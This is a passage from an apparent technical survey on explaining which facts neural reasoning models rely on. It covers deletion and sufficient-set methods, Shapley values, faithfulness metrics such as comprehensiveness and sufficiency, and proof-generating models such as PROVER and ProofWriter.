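- Colin has recovered.

Under the closed-world assumption, the first two sentences alone imply that Colin can fly. Adding the next two reverses the answer, and adding the last one changes it back.

If the procedure works up from the bottom of the list, it first removes "Colin has recovered", which changes the answer, so it puts the sentence back. It then discards the two sentences about wounds and keeps the first two sentences on the list. The resulting set of three sentences is not minimal, because the recovery makes no difference if no wound is stated. If the procedure works down from the top, it returns only the first two sentences. That set is minimal, but it omits the recovery, without which the full theory would imply that Colin cannot fly.

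The hitting-set link fails as well. "Colin has recovered" is an answer-changing set by itself, but it belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

Formal work on classifiers avoids the problem by requiring that a sufficient set keep the prediction the same whatever values the other features take. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* notes that this definition is monotone for any classifier. For a theory, the answer must stay the same whichever of the other sentences are present. Under this stricter definition, the first two sentences about Colin are not sufficient, because adding the two about wounds reverses the answer. The first two together with the sentence about his recovery are sufficient, and the hitting-set link holds again. Most readers would probably also prefer that list. But checking a set of three sentences in a theory of 19 means trying every combination of the other 16,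 which takes 65,536 runs instead of one.

A neural model can violate monotonicity even when the theory contains no negation. This happened very rarely in Clark and colleagues' removal test. In 10 of the critical deletions, the model wrongly answered "false" on the full theory and then "true" after the deletion, although the statement no longer had a proof. But the deletion algorithm removes many sentences one after another, and nobody has measured how often RuleTaker's answers reverse on heavily shortened theories. A cautious experimenter would run the procedure in several orders and retest each sentence in the final set.

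### The cost of the smallest set

Readers usually want a short list, but the deletion algorithm does not always find the shortest. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, review what is known about how hard it is to find the shortest list. Much of it goes back to Barceló and colleagues' *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020).

| Task for a single prediction | Decision tree | Neural network |
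|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-hard | $\Sigma_2^P$-hard |
| Smallest answer-changing set | Polynomial time | NP-hard |

The running time of a polynomial-time task grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. An NP-hard task is at least as difficult as a large class of problems, such as scheduling and route planning, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. The label $\Sigma_2^P$-hard marks a higher level of difficulty. The stricter definition of sufficiency reaches this level because it puts one search inside another. One must find a set such that no change to the other features alters the prediction, and ruling out every such change is already hard for a neural network. For an answer-changing set, one only has to find a single change that alters the prediction. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that one can list every answer-changing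 set for a decision tree in polynomial time.

Bassan and colleagues prove that, for single predictions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a sufficient set within any bounded multiple of the smallest size, on the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution. Loosening the definition of sufficiency can make the problem harder. If a set only has to preserve the prediction with, say, 95% probability when the other features vary at random, fixing one more feature can lower that probability, so monotonicity no longer holds. Finding even a minimal set then becomes NP-hard for decision trees, although it is easy under the stricter definition.

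These are worst-case results about classifiers, and the problem is easier for short theories. If a set of sentences counts as sufficient whenever the model gives the same answer with everything else deleted, checking one set takes one run. A theory of 19 sentences has 524,288 subsets, of which 16,663 contain between one and five sentences. With a small classifier like RuleTaker's, all 16,663 could be tested. For a model that reads 100 retrieved passages, there are about 75 million groups of exactly five, which is too many to test exhaustively.

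An experimenter can also use hitting sets to find a smallest sufficient set. The experimenter keeps a collection of the answer-changing sets found so far and picks a smallest hitting set, which is a smallest set of sentences that includes at least one from each. If the model gives its original answer on those sentences alone, they form a smallest sufficient set. If it doesn't, the sentences left out contain an answer-changing set that isn't in the collection, so the experimenter adds it and tries again. Finding a smallest hitting set is also NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern solvers can handle it in practice and that this method is often faster than a direct search. Like the deletion algorithm, this method relies on monotonicity.

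### Dividing the credit

Some methods give every sentence a score instead of returning sets. The best known score is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of a group among its members. Imagine adding the sentences of a theory one at a time in random order. At some point "Bob is green" becomes provable, and the sentence added at that point gets the credit. A sentence's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In symbols, let $v(S)$ be 1 if the set $S$ proves the statement and 0 if not. In a theory $N$ of $n$ sentences, the value of sentence $i$ is

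$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The sentences about Dave and about young people never complete a proof, so they score zero and can be ignored. "Rough people are green" gets the credit when one of the two routes is already complete before it arrives. It is equally likely to arrive in any of the five positions among the remaining sentences. If it arrives first or second, no route is complete. If it arrives third, two of the four other sentences are present, and two of the six possible pairs make a complete route. If it arrives fourth or fifth, at least one route is complete. Its value is $\frac{1}{5}\left(0+0+\frac{1}{3}+1+1\right)=\frac{7}{15}$. All the values add up to 1, so the other four sentences split the remaining 8/15 equally and get 2/15 each.

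In the original theory, which had a single proof, each of the three sentences had a value of 1/3. Adding the facts about weight raised the shared rule to about 0.47 and lowered "Bob is big" to about 0.13. Repetition has a stronger effect. If the original theory stated "Bob is big" twice, each copy would get 1/12 and the two rules 5/12 each, so the fact's total credit would fall from 1/3 to 1/6.

Computing exact values for a theory of 19 sentences requires the model's answer on all 524,288 subsets, so practical tools estimate them. The values also don't show which sentences work together, so nobody could reconstruct either proof from them. They would be the same if "Bob is big" worked together with "Heavy people are rough" and "Bob is heavy" with "Big people are rough".

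*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes RISE, a method that takes nearly the opposite approach to redundancy. RISE scores each part of the input by its unique information (conditional mutual information), meaning how much that part helps to predict the model's output when all the other parts are already known. It then divides each amount by the total to get a share. If two parts are exact duplicates, neither adds anything to the other, so both score zero.

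Sengupta and colleagues motivate the method with a walker who hears the same directions to a café from two people and turns left. They argue that an explanation should credit mainly the first person and give the second almost nothing. Their formula cannot do this because it gives identical parts the same score, which is zero according to their own corollary. That zero depends on the copies always changing together. Different facts that support the same conclusion, such as being big and being heavy, are not duplicates in that sense, and the sentences stating them can score above zero if the facts vary independently across the inputs considered.

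The experiments are too small to show that RISE improves on deletion. In a test on 30 examples with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, RISE and leave-one-out removal scored the same on both measures. In another test, on 20 reading-comprehension examples, the researchers measured how much each method split credit between duplicates. Lower scores are better on this measure, and RISE scored 0.50, compared with 0.73 for a deletion-based method and 0.29 for a method based on the model's attention weights.

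### Two sufficient causes at once

Philosophers and lawyers studied this problem long before it came up in neural models. Two arsonists light separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Under the usual legal test, a defendant caused the loss only if the house would have survived but for their fire. The house would have burned down anyway, so neither arsonist counts as a cause. The "but for" test fails in such cases of overdetermination for the same reason that leave-one-out removal misses "Bob is big".

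One remedy is to ask whether a factor belongs to a sufficient set. J. L. Mackie, in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), proposed that what people call a cause is often a necessary part of some condition that is sufficient for the effect, though other conditions would have been sufficient too. Each fire meets this description, and so does "Bob is big". Another remedy is to ask whether the factor would make a difference after some other changes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), define a factor's degree of responsibility as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on it. The answer depends on "Bob is big" once "Bob is heavy" is removed, so $k$ is 1 and the degree is 1/2.

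| Method | "Rough people are green" | "Bob is big" | "Dave is young" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out removal | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Deletion algorithm, one run | Listed | Depends on the order | Not listed |
| Shapley value | 7/15 | 2/15 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The best result depends on the reader's purpose. A reader who wants to check that "Bob is green" is warranted needs only one minimal sufficient set, and it hardly matters which. A reader who wants to know how secure the conclusion is needs all of them. In the example, they show that the conclusion would still hold if there were a mistake about Bob's size, but not if there were a mistake about rough people.

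Someone who wants to change the answer, or to find out what could change it, needs the answer-changing sets. Ignatiev and colleagues used them on a model trained to tell real images of handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For a typical image, many single pixels near the edge were answer-changing sets. The generator tended to leave a few grey pixels there, and the model relied on this flaw. A sufficient set for the same prediction would have been larger and would probably have obscured the pattern.

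Scores are convenient for ranking, but a zero is easy to misread. When two duplicates each have a RISE score of zero, either copy can be removed, but deleting everything that scores zero would remove both and lose the information. This mistake is more serious when someone has planted the text. Sengupta and colleagues hope that RISE will help expose malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, but if an attacker inserts the same instruction twice, each copy scores zero. Leave-one-out removal misses both copies too. Removing sentences in pairs would reveal them, but it would take 171 runs for a theory of 19 sentences and 4,950 for 100 passages.

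None of these methods can distinguish overdetermination from what philosophers call pre-emption. In the standard example, two children throw stones at a bottle, and the first stone to arrive shatters it. The second would have shattered it a moment later but plays no part. Suppose one model always checks whether Bob is big and considers his weight only if that check fails, while another always combines the two facts. On the full theory, the first model never uses Bob's weight. Yet both models give the same label after every possible deletion, so they have the same sufficient sets, answer-changing sets and Shapley values. The scores behind the labels might differ, since losing one of two combined reasons may lower the second model's confidence, but a difference in scores would not be conclusive.

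Anyone can read a decision tree's steps, so it clearly shows the difference between the facts a prediction requires and the facts the model checks. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* describes a tree for tic-tac-toe positions that checks five squares to reach one of its predictions. The contents of two of those squares guarantee the prediction and form the only minimal sufficient set. Marques-Silva considers the pair a far more intuitive explanation than the full path. That seems right for someone who wants to know what the prediction requires, but someone who wants to know what the tree did would need to follow the full path.

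## How the identification of facts is scored

Researchers can score a method's list of facts in two ways. They can compare the list with gold premises, which measures how well it agrees with the choice of a theorem prover or a person. They can also rerun the model without the listed facts, or with only those facts, to test whether the list is faithful to what the model used. RuleTaker's F1 mixed the two, since it used gold premises to score a list made by rerunning the model. Most later work uses only one of these tests, and a list can do well on one and badly on the other.

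### Supporting facts in HotpotQA

A theorem prover can supply gold premises for a logic puzzle, but people have to mark them for questions about ordinary text. In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked them to write questions that require both. The workers also marked the supporting facts, which are the sentences that determine the answer. The dataset has about 113,000 questions. In the usual test, a model receives the two gold paragraphs mixed with eight distractors and returns an answer and a list of supporting sentences.

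Supporting-fact F1 and exact match compare this list with the marked sentences. A joint score multiplies the precision of the answer (the share of its words that are correct) by the precision of the list, does the same for recall, and computes F1 from the two products. The first baseline model had a supporting-fact F1 of 66.7% and an exact match of 22%, so most of its lists were only partly right. Its joint F1 was 40.9%.

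Yang and colleagues had other workers redo 1,000 questions, and found that people agreed less about the supporting facts than about the answers. One of their printed examples shows why. The question concerns a musician in Mother Love Bone who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. It asks which band he had belonged to earlier, and the answer is Malfunkshun. In shortened form, the five gold sentences are:

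- "Return to Olympus" is Malfunkshun's only album.
- It came out after the death of the band's singer, Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone.
- Mother Love Bone was a rock band from Seattle.
- Its frontman, Andrew Wood, helped the Seattle music scene to succeed.
- Wood died days before the planned release of the band's debut album, "Apple".

The gold list is sufficient but probably not minimal. The two sentences about Malfunkshun and the one about "Apple" are arguably enough, because they connect Wood to both bands. A model that listed only those three would have a precision of 1, a recall of 3/5, an F1 of 0.75 and an exact match of 0.

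### Several correct lists

Gold labels are more misleading when any one of several sets of facts is enough to support the answer. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, give an example from FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. The claim is that Joan Crawford had four marriages. One sentence in the article states that she married four times, and the next states that her first three marriages ended in divorce and the last with her husband's death. Either sentence is enough to support the claim. If the gold list contains both, a method that returns one of them has a recall of 1/2. If annotators marked only one and the method returns the other, F1 is 0.

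Glockner and colleagues compare each list with the gold set it most resembles, so when either of two sentences would be enough, a list containing just one of them gets full marks. This works only if annotators have marked every alternative, but FEVER's annotations are incomplete.

Alternatives seem fairly uncommon in HotpotQA, at least between paragraphs. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) asked people whether a randomly chosen distractor could replace a gold paragraph. It could in only 2 of 115 questions. One of these requires John Dolmayan's profession. The gold paragraph is about Dolmayan, but a paragraph about his band also lists him as its drummer. If each of the eight distractors has a 1.7% chance of being an alternative, about 13% of questions have at least one. That estimate rests on two cases, so it could easily be off by a factor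 of two or more.

### Finding the facts without connecting them

Even a perfect match with the gold list doesn't show that a model combined the facts on it. Suppose a question asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. One paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another gives 1947 as the year of India's independence. If only one paragraph mentions the Cold War and only one gives a date of independence, a model can pick out both by their subject matter. It then has the right answer and the right supporting facts without having compared the dates. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning, and they test for it as follows:

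1. Delete one gold paragraph and record the model's answer, its confidence and its list of facts.
2. Restore that paragraph, delete the other gold paragraph and record the same things.
3. Keep the more confident of the two answers, and merge the two lists.

If the result is correct, the model could have produced it without ever having the two paragraphs together.

Trivedi and colleagues applied the test to XLNet, a transformer then close to the state of the art, which had an answer F1 of 71.9% on HotpotQA. Disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 points of that score, and the remainder was about the same for a much simpler model. Most of the apparent progress from the simpler model to XLNet may therefore not have involved combining facts.

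Trivedi and colleagues also trained XLNet on the reduced texts to see how high a score disconnected reasoning could reach. The merged lists had an F1 of 91.2% for paragraphs and 75.7% for sentences. For sentences, an ordinary XLNet given all ten paragraphs scored 83.9%, and the original HotpotQA baseline scored 66.7%. A model that never receives both gold paragraphs at once can therefore outscore a published baseline at identifying the supporting facts. It was helped by being able to learn that each reduced text contained exactly one gold paragraph, and Trivedi and colleagues treat these figures as upper estimates.

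The test has two weaknesses. A model may process a reduced text differently from the full one, so success on the parts doesn't prove that it processes the whole the same way. Trivedi and colleagues tried to limit this problem by briefly training the model on reduced texts, which hardly changed the results. The test also penalises a model that learned in training when the Cold War began and correctly connects that date to India's independence. This second weakness matters more for current models, which have learned far more facts.

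To reduce disconnected reasoning, Trivedi and colleagues added versions of each question with a gold paragraph missing, and gave credit only if the model also recognised that the remaining text was insufficient. This lowered the answer F1 that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning from 59.8% to 40.7%.

Glockner and colleagues found a similar problem in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset in which a model labels each proposed answer true or false and the gold evidence always spans several sentences. Models that based each label on a single sentence were 67% to 69% accurate, about the same as BERT with the whole text (68%). A model that could select two sentences and had trained on the gold evidence gave the right label and selected a complete gold set only 7.1% of the time. When the researchers deleted all the gold evidence, BERT still labelled 82% of the false answers correctly,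 but only 28% of the true ones. It apparently output "false" when it found no support, much as the closed-world assumption prescribes, and no list of sentences can fully account for a label produced that way.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

To test a list on the model itself, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores that have become standard. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Let $x$ be the full input, $r$ the listed facts, $x \setminus r$ the input without those facts, and $p$ the probability the model gives to its original answer. Then

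$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r).$$

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that removing the facts makes the answer worse. A low sufficiency score is also good, despite the name, because it means that the facts alone preserve the answer.

Suppose a list consists of the three sentences in the original Bob theory that prove "Bob is green". The model gives "true" a probability of 0.90 on the full theory, 0.30 without those three sentences, and 0.85 with only those three. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, which are both good scores.

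In the extended theory, Bob is also heavy and heavy people are rough, so "Bob is rough" follows by two routes. Suppose the model uses both, but a method lists only "Bob is big" and "Big people are rough". The probability might be 0.86 without these two sentences, because the route through Bob's weight is intact, and 0.85 with only these two. Sufficiency is again 0.05, but comprehensiveness is just 0.04, although the model used both sentences. If the list also included the two sentences about weight, the probability without all four might fall to 0.30, and comprehensiveness would rise to 0.60. Low comprehensiveness can therefore mean either that the listed facts are irrelevant or that other facts also support the answer.

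A list can also have high comprehensiveness but poor sufficiency. For the answer "Bob is green", a list containing only the rule "Rough people are green" would score this way, because the rule is an answer-changing set but proves nothing about Bob without other facts.

Neither score means much without a limit on the list's length, because a list of the entire theory has a perfect sufficiency of 0 and usually a high comprehensiveness. For methods that rank words by importance, DeYoung and colleagues therefore score the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They also report the scores of randomly chosen words. A good sufficiency is informative only if random lists do worse, since for the always-green model every list has a sufficiency of 0, including a list about Dave.

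### When the two kinds of score disagree

DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of ranking words. The first uses the model's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the next stage of processing. The second uses gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's numerical representation. The third, LIME, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple formula to the results.

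The table below gives their results for CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The agreement column summarises precision and recall against the human labels across all cut-offs, and higher is better.

| Ranking | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.217 |
| Gradient | 0.585 | 0.124 | 0.226 |
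| LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
| Random | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.224 |

LIME agrees with people less than a random ranking does, yet the words it ranks highly affect the model's answers the most. Someone who chose a method by its agreement with people would choose attention, whose highly ranked words affect the answers hardly more than randomly chosen words do. The pattern is fairly general, as attention had the best agreement on five of the seven datasets, while LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six. LIME has an advantage on these last two scores because it builds its ranking from the same kind of experiment used to compute them.

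In *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) found the same disagreement between whole models on HotpotQA. Some outputs omitted the sentence containing the model's answer from the list of supporting facts, and others listed facts unrelated to the answer. Supporting-fact F1 can still be 0.5 in such cases, and it can be 0 for a list that fully accounts for a wrong answer.

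Schuff and colleagues propose an alternative score that needs no gold labels. They remove up to four of the facts that the model lists and record the share of answers that change, $c_{\text{rel}}$. Then they do the same with unlisted facts to get $c_{\text{irr}}$. The score is $c_{\text{rel}}/(1+c_{\text{irr}})$. For an existing model, removing listed facts changed 77.1% of answers and removing unlisted facts changed 16.4%, which gives a score of 0.66. They then changed the training to tie the answer more closely to the list. This raised the score to 0.73, although supporting-fact F1 fell from 79.3% to 75.6%.

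Forty people then judged whether the models' answers were correct, using the lists as evidence. They accepted wrong answers less often with the retrained model, and even less often with a redesigned model whose removal score was 0.76. Ranking the three models by removal score matched this order, while ranking them by supporting-fact F1 did not. This is suggestive but weak evidence, since a random ranking would match one time in six.

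### Are shortened inputs too strange?

Scores based on deletion are valid only if a change in the answer reflects the loss of information. But a neural network's behaviour is reliable, if at all, only on inputs similar to its training data, and a text with half its words missing may be unlike anything in that data. The answer may then change, or stay the same, because the input is unusual.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed how odd the results can be. Their procedure, which resembles the deletion algorithm, repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the answer stays the same. They applied it to the questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and left the accompanying paragraphs whole. When they reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and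 its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. By the formula above, "did" has a sufficiency of −0.13, which is better than the full question's score of 0.

On average, 2.3 words of each question remained. People's answers had an F1 of 32% on the reduced questions, compared with 81% on the originals. When shown a reduced question beside a version with random words deleted, people preferred the reduced one only 54% of the time.

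The word "did" is sufficient for this model, in the sense that the model gives the same answer without the other words. This does not show that the model ignored "Tesla" and "money" in the full question. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because training had not taught the models to be unsure about nonsense. They continued training on reduced questions to make the model less certain about them. Accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same, and the average number of remaining words rose to 5.0.

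Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed another fix in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which is to retrain the model after the deletion. Their method, remove-and-retrain, deletes the inputs ranked most important from every example in the dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures the fall in accuracy. Because the new model is trained on data with the same gaps, any fall should reflect lost information. In a test on artificial data, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed, when the deletions began to reach informative inputs.

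The drawback of retraining is that it measures whether the remaining data contain enough information for some model, rather than what the original model relied on. If the original model used only Bob's size, a new one could learn to use his weight, and accuracy would not fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when inputs are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. A retrained image classifier can also use the positions of the missing pixels as cues, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out.

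Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with Hooker and colleagues about why inputs unlike the training data are a problem. They argue that for a single trained model, the deletion is clearly what caused the change in output. Their objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on such inputs the output depends heavily on accidents such as the random numbers used to start training. They give the example of a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Deleting the word leaves only a placeholder that the model never saw during this training, so the word's importance score depends on a largely arbitrary output.

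The way words are deleted can also affect how much accuracy falls, even when the words are the same. On one set of film reviews, replacing words with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than replacing the same words with a standard placeholder.

They fix this by training the model on texts with gaps. Each batch includes a second copy of every text, with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random and the correct label unchanged. This training lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points on average and almost eliminated the differences between ways of deleting words. It also lowered comprehensiveness on every dataset when a random search picked the best list it could find. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, comprehensiveness fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

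Hase and colleagues conclude that strange inputs had inflated the earlier scores, because a search can find odd fragments that push a model's confidence close to 0 or 1. This is a serious concern for anyone who uses these scores to choose explanations. But part of the fall may have come from the training itself. A model trained to give the original label when most of the text is missing also learns to guess from very little, which would lower comprehensiveness. Feng and colleagues' repair has the opposite effect, making the model less confident when words are missing. The choice of repair therefore affects the score, and each repair produces a new model that may rely on different facts from the old one.

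Logic puzzles offer a better option, because a theorem prover can work out the correct label for every shortened theory. Training a model on shortened theories with their correct labels, much as Bao and colleagues did with missing rules, doesn't reward it for always keeping its original answer or for always becoming unsure. Even without such training, the objection that shortened inputs look unlike the training data is weaker for these puzzles. RuleTaker's training theories varied widely in length, so a theory with one sentence missing looks quite normal, unlike a question reduced to "did".

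### Do the scores agree with one another?

DeYoung and colleagues' results suggest that even comprehensiveness and sufficiency often rank methods differently. On five of the seven datasets, including CoS-E, gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. Some difference is reasonable because the two scores measure different things, but a claim that one method is "more faithful" than another can therefore depend on which score is used.

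Direct comparisons of these scores from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and related recent work gives little reason to expect the scores to agree. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey, still treats plausibility and faithfulness as separate kinds of evaluation. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), a version of which appeared at a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent bias in remove-and-retrain scores related to how blurry an importance map is. Such a bias could change the ranking of methods for reasons unrelated to what the model used. For now, a method's good result on one score is not evidence that it will do well on another.

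The table assumes a model that classifies or gives short answers. Longer generated text needs scores of its own.

| Score | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| F1 or exact match with gold premises | Whether the list matches what a prover or annotator marked | Whether the model used those facts, or whether an unmarked alternative is equally good |
| F1 with the closest gold set | Whether the list matches one of several marked alternatives | Whether the model used that alternative or another |
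| Disconnected-reasoning test | How much of a score is possible without having the facts together | Whether the model combined the facts when it had the full text |
| Comprehensiveness | Whether removing the listed facts together lowers the answer's probability | Whether facts with a low score were irrelevant or had a backup |
| Sufficiency | Whether the listed facts alone preserve the answer's probability | Whether the model used them on the full input, or would have given the same answer to almost anything |
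| Fact-removal score | Whether answers change more when listed facts go than when unlisted ones do | Whether the listed facts are correct, or whether redundancy hid their effect |
| Remove-and-retrain | Whether the remaining data still support accurate answers | What the original model relied on for a particular answer |
| Deletion scores after training with gaps | How a model used to missing text responds to a deletion | What the model relied on before that training |

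## Models trained to name their premises and write proofs

A theorem prover can mark the correct premises for hundreds of thousands of logic puzzles, which is enough data to train a model to output the premises. Training resembles RuleTaker's, except that the model learns to reproduce a gold proof as well as a label for each example. The trained model gives an answer and a list of premises in one run, whereas leave-one-out removal takes about 20. But the list is a prediction, so it can be wrong about which premises prove the answer in the theory, which ones the model's answer depends on, or both.

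### PROVER's three modules

Saha and colleagues built PROVER by adding two classifiers to RuleTaker's design. The underlying transformer, RoBERTa, converts each token of the theory and the statement into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. Three modules use these vectors:

- The answer module takes one vector that summarises the whole input and outputs "true" or "false", exactly as RuleTaker does.
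- The sentence module averages the vectors of the tokens in each sentence and labels the sentence as inside or outside the proof.
- The link module takes two sentences at a time, combines their vectors with the difference between them, and outputs whether the first feeds into the second. The difference allows it to distinguish a link from its reverse.

For "Bob is green", the correct output is "true", the three sentences of the proof, and two links between them. One link runs from "Bob is big" to "Big people are rough", and the other runs from that rule to "Rough people are green". PROVER can also include an extra item in a proof to stand for whatever the theory fails to prove. Rules with "not", such as the one about birds that are not abnormal, need this item.

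The link module scores each pair separately, so its raw output can be a proof in two unconnected pieces. A final search therefore keeps the chosen sentences fixed and looks for the best legal set of links. Let $\phi_{mn}$ be the probability that the module gives to a link from $m$ to $n$, and let $e_{mn}$ be 1 if the proof includes that link and 0 if not. The search maximises

$$\sum_{m \neq n} \bigl[\phi_{mn}e_{mn} + (1-\phi_{mn})(1-e_{mn})\bigr]$$

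under the conditions that links join only chosen sentences, that none leads into a fact, and that the proof is connected. To check the last condition, the program treats links as pipes. If a proof has five sentences, five units of water enter at one of them and each sentence drains one unit, which works only if the pipes reach every sentence. This condition turned out to matter little, since without it only 57 of about 20,000 test proofs were disconnected.

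The table gives PROVER's results in per cent. A proof counts only if it exactly matches one of the gold proofs.

| Depth | Questions | Correct answer | Exact sentence set | Exact proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,299 | 100 | 98.6 | 98.4 |
| 1 | 4,434 | 99.0 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| 3 | 2,396 | 99.1 | 82.3 | 80.5 |
| 5 | 2,003 | 99.3 | 76.0 | 65.1 |
| All | 20,192 | 99.3 | 89.2 | 87.1 |

Exact matching counts a long proof as wrong even if it contains only one error. At depth 5, PROVER gets about six of the seven links right on average. Of its wrong sentence sets at that depth, 42% only omitted sentences, 25% only added them, and the remaining third did both. The wrong sets were therefore more likely to lack a needed sentence than to include an unneeded one.

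### Right answers with wrong premises

At depth 5, PROVER gave the right answer with a wrong proof for 34% of questions. These answers may have depended on the right premises, which the sentence and link modules failed to identify, or on something else, such as the statistical regularities that Zhang and colleagues found in BERT's puzzles. Both are possible because the answer module receives nothing from those two modules and shares only RoBERTa's vectors with them.

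Some of the results suggest that answering and naming premises are largely separate skills. RuleTaker, which isn't trained on proofs, answers almost as many questions correctly as PROVER. When Saha and colleagues cut the training data from 70,000 examples to 30,000, PROVER still answered 97.8% of questions correctly, but the share for which it named exactly the right sentences fell from 89.2% to 77.9%. This doesn't prove that PROVER answers without using the premises, because picking the exact set from about 20 sentences is harder than choosing between two labels. Training on proofs also affects answers in some conditions. When both models were trained only on questions that a lookup can settle, PROVER's accuracy on the full test was about 15 percentage points higher than RuleTaker's.

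Saha and colleagues argue that PROVER's answers and proofs are consistent, because the answer is almost always right when the proof is right. On the main test, this is nearly guaranteed because almost all answers are right. At depth 5, 99.3% of answers and 65.1% of proofs are right, so both would be right 64.6% of the time even if they were unrelated. The actual figure is 65.1%. The results on hand-written rules about electrical circuits are better evidence. On the largest set, 84.8% of answers and 80.6% of proofs were right, and both were right 80.6% of the time, compared with the 68% expected if they were unrelated. Answers and proofs therefore tend to be right or wrong together, but unfamiliar wording could cause both to fail without one depending on the other.

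A more direct test would delete the sentences that PROVER leaves out of a proof and check whether its answer changes. Saha and colleagues did not include this test when they repeated the removal test.

### ProofWriter: whole proofs and single steps

Tafjord and colleagues treated a proof as text to be generated. Their model, ProofWriter, is a version of the transformer T5, and it refers to the sentences of a theory by number. They trained it in two ways. The all-at-once version receives the theory and the statement, and outputs the answer followed by a complete proof. The iterative version works in small steps:

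1. The model receives the theory and writes one new conclusion that follows from a single rule, along with the numbers of the sentences that support it.
2. A program adds the conclusion to the theory as a new fact.
3. The first two steps repeat until the model outputs "None".
4. The program looks for the statement among the conclusions. If it is there, the answer is "true", and the program joins the single steps into a proof.

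The iterative version should derive "Bob is rough", "Bob is green" and "Dave is kind" from the Bob theory. It would not derive "Bob is kind", which therefore counts as false.

The all-at-once version of ProofWriter produced exact proofs for 96.2% of the questions, compared with 87.1% for PROVER on the same questions. At depth 5, the in-order figures were 86.4% and 65.1%. The two models' answers were equally accurate. It's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from generating proofs as text, because ProofWriter has 11 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as PROVER. It may also have had an easier task on unprovable statements, for which it outputs only "None", while PROVER has to reproduce the shallowest failed branch of the search for a proof.

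The two versions of ProofWriter differ most on proofs longer than those in their training data. The next table shows the results, in per cent, for models trained on proofs up to depth 3.

| Depth | All-at-once: answers | All-at-once: proofs | Iterative: answers | Iterative: proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.2 | 93.4 | 99.7 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 69.9 | 99.7 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 27.4 | 98.9 | 87.8 |

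The all-at-once version wasn't trained on depth-5 proofs, but the iterative version can build them from single steps like those in its training data. These figures are for the closed-world data. On the open-world data, the all-at-once version gave the right answer to 93.7% of depth-5 questions but the right proof for only 35.1%, so for more than half of the questions it gave a correct answer with a wrong proof.

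### Do iterative proofs record what the model did?

Tafjord and colleagues claim that iterative proofs are faithful by definition, because they consist of inferences the model actually made. They describe an all-at-once proof as a string generated after the fact. The order of the output supports that description. The model writes the answer before the proof, so the written proof cannot have influenced the answer.

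They also tested the all-at-once proofs by giving the model each step as a separate question. Nearly all the correct proofs passed at depths the model had trained on, but when the model trained to depth 3 wrote depth-5 proofs, only about half of the correct ones passed. The failures seem to come mainly from proofs that cite the right sentences but state the wrong intermediate conclusions.

The claim about the iterative version holds between steps. When the model derives "Bob is green", its input contains "Bob is rough" because the model wrote it earlier, and the final answer comes from looking through the conclusions. The claim is weaker within a step, because the model receives the entire theory and writes the conclusion before citing sentences. Nothing forces the citations to match whatever produced the conclusion. Likewise, nothing forces PROVER's whole proofs to match whatever produced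 its answers.

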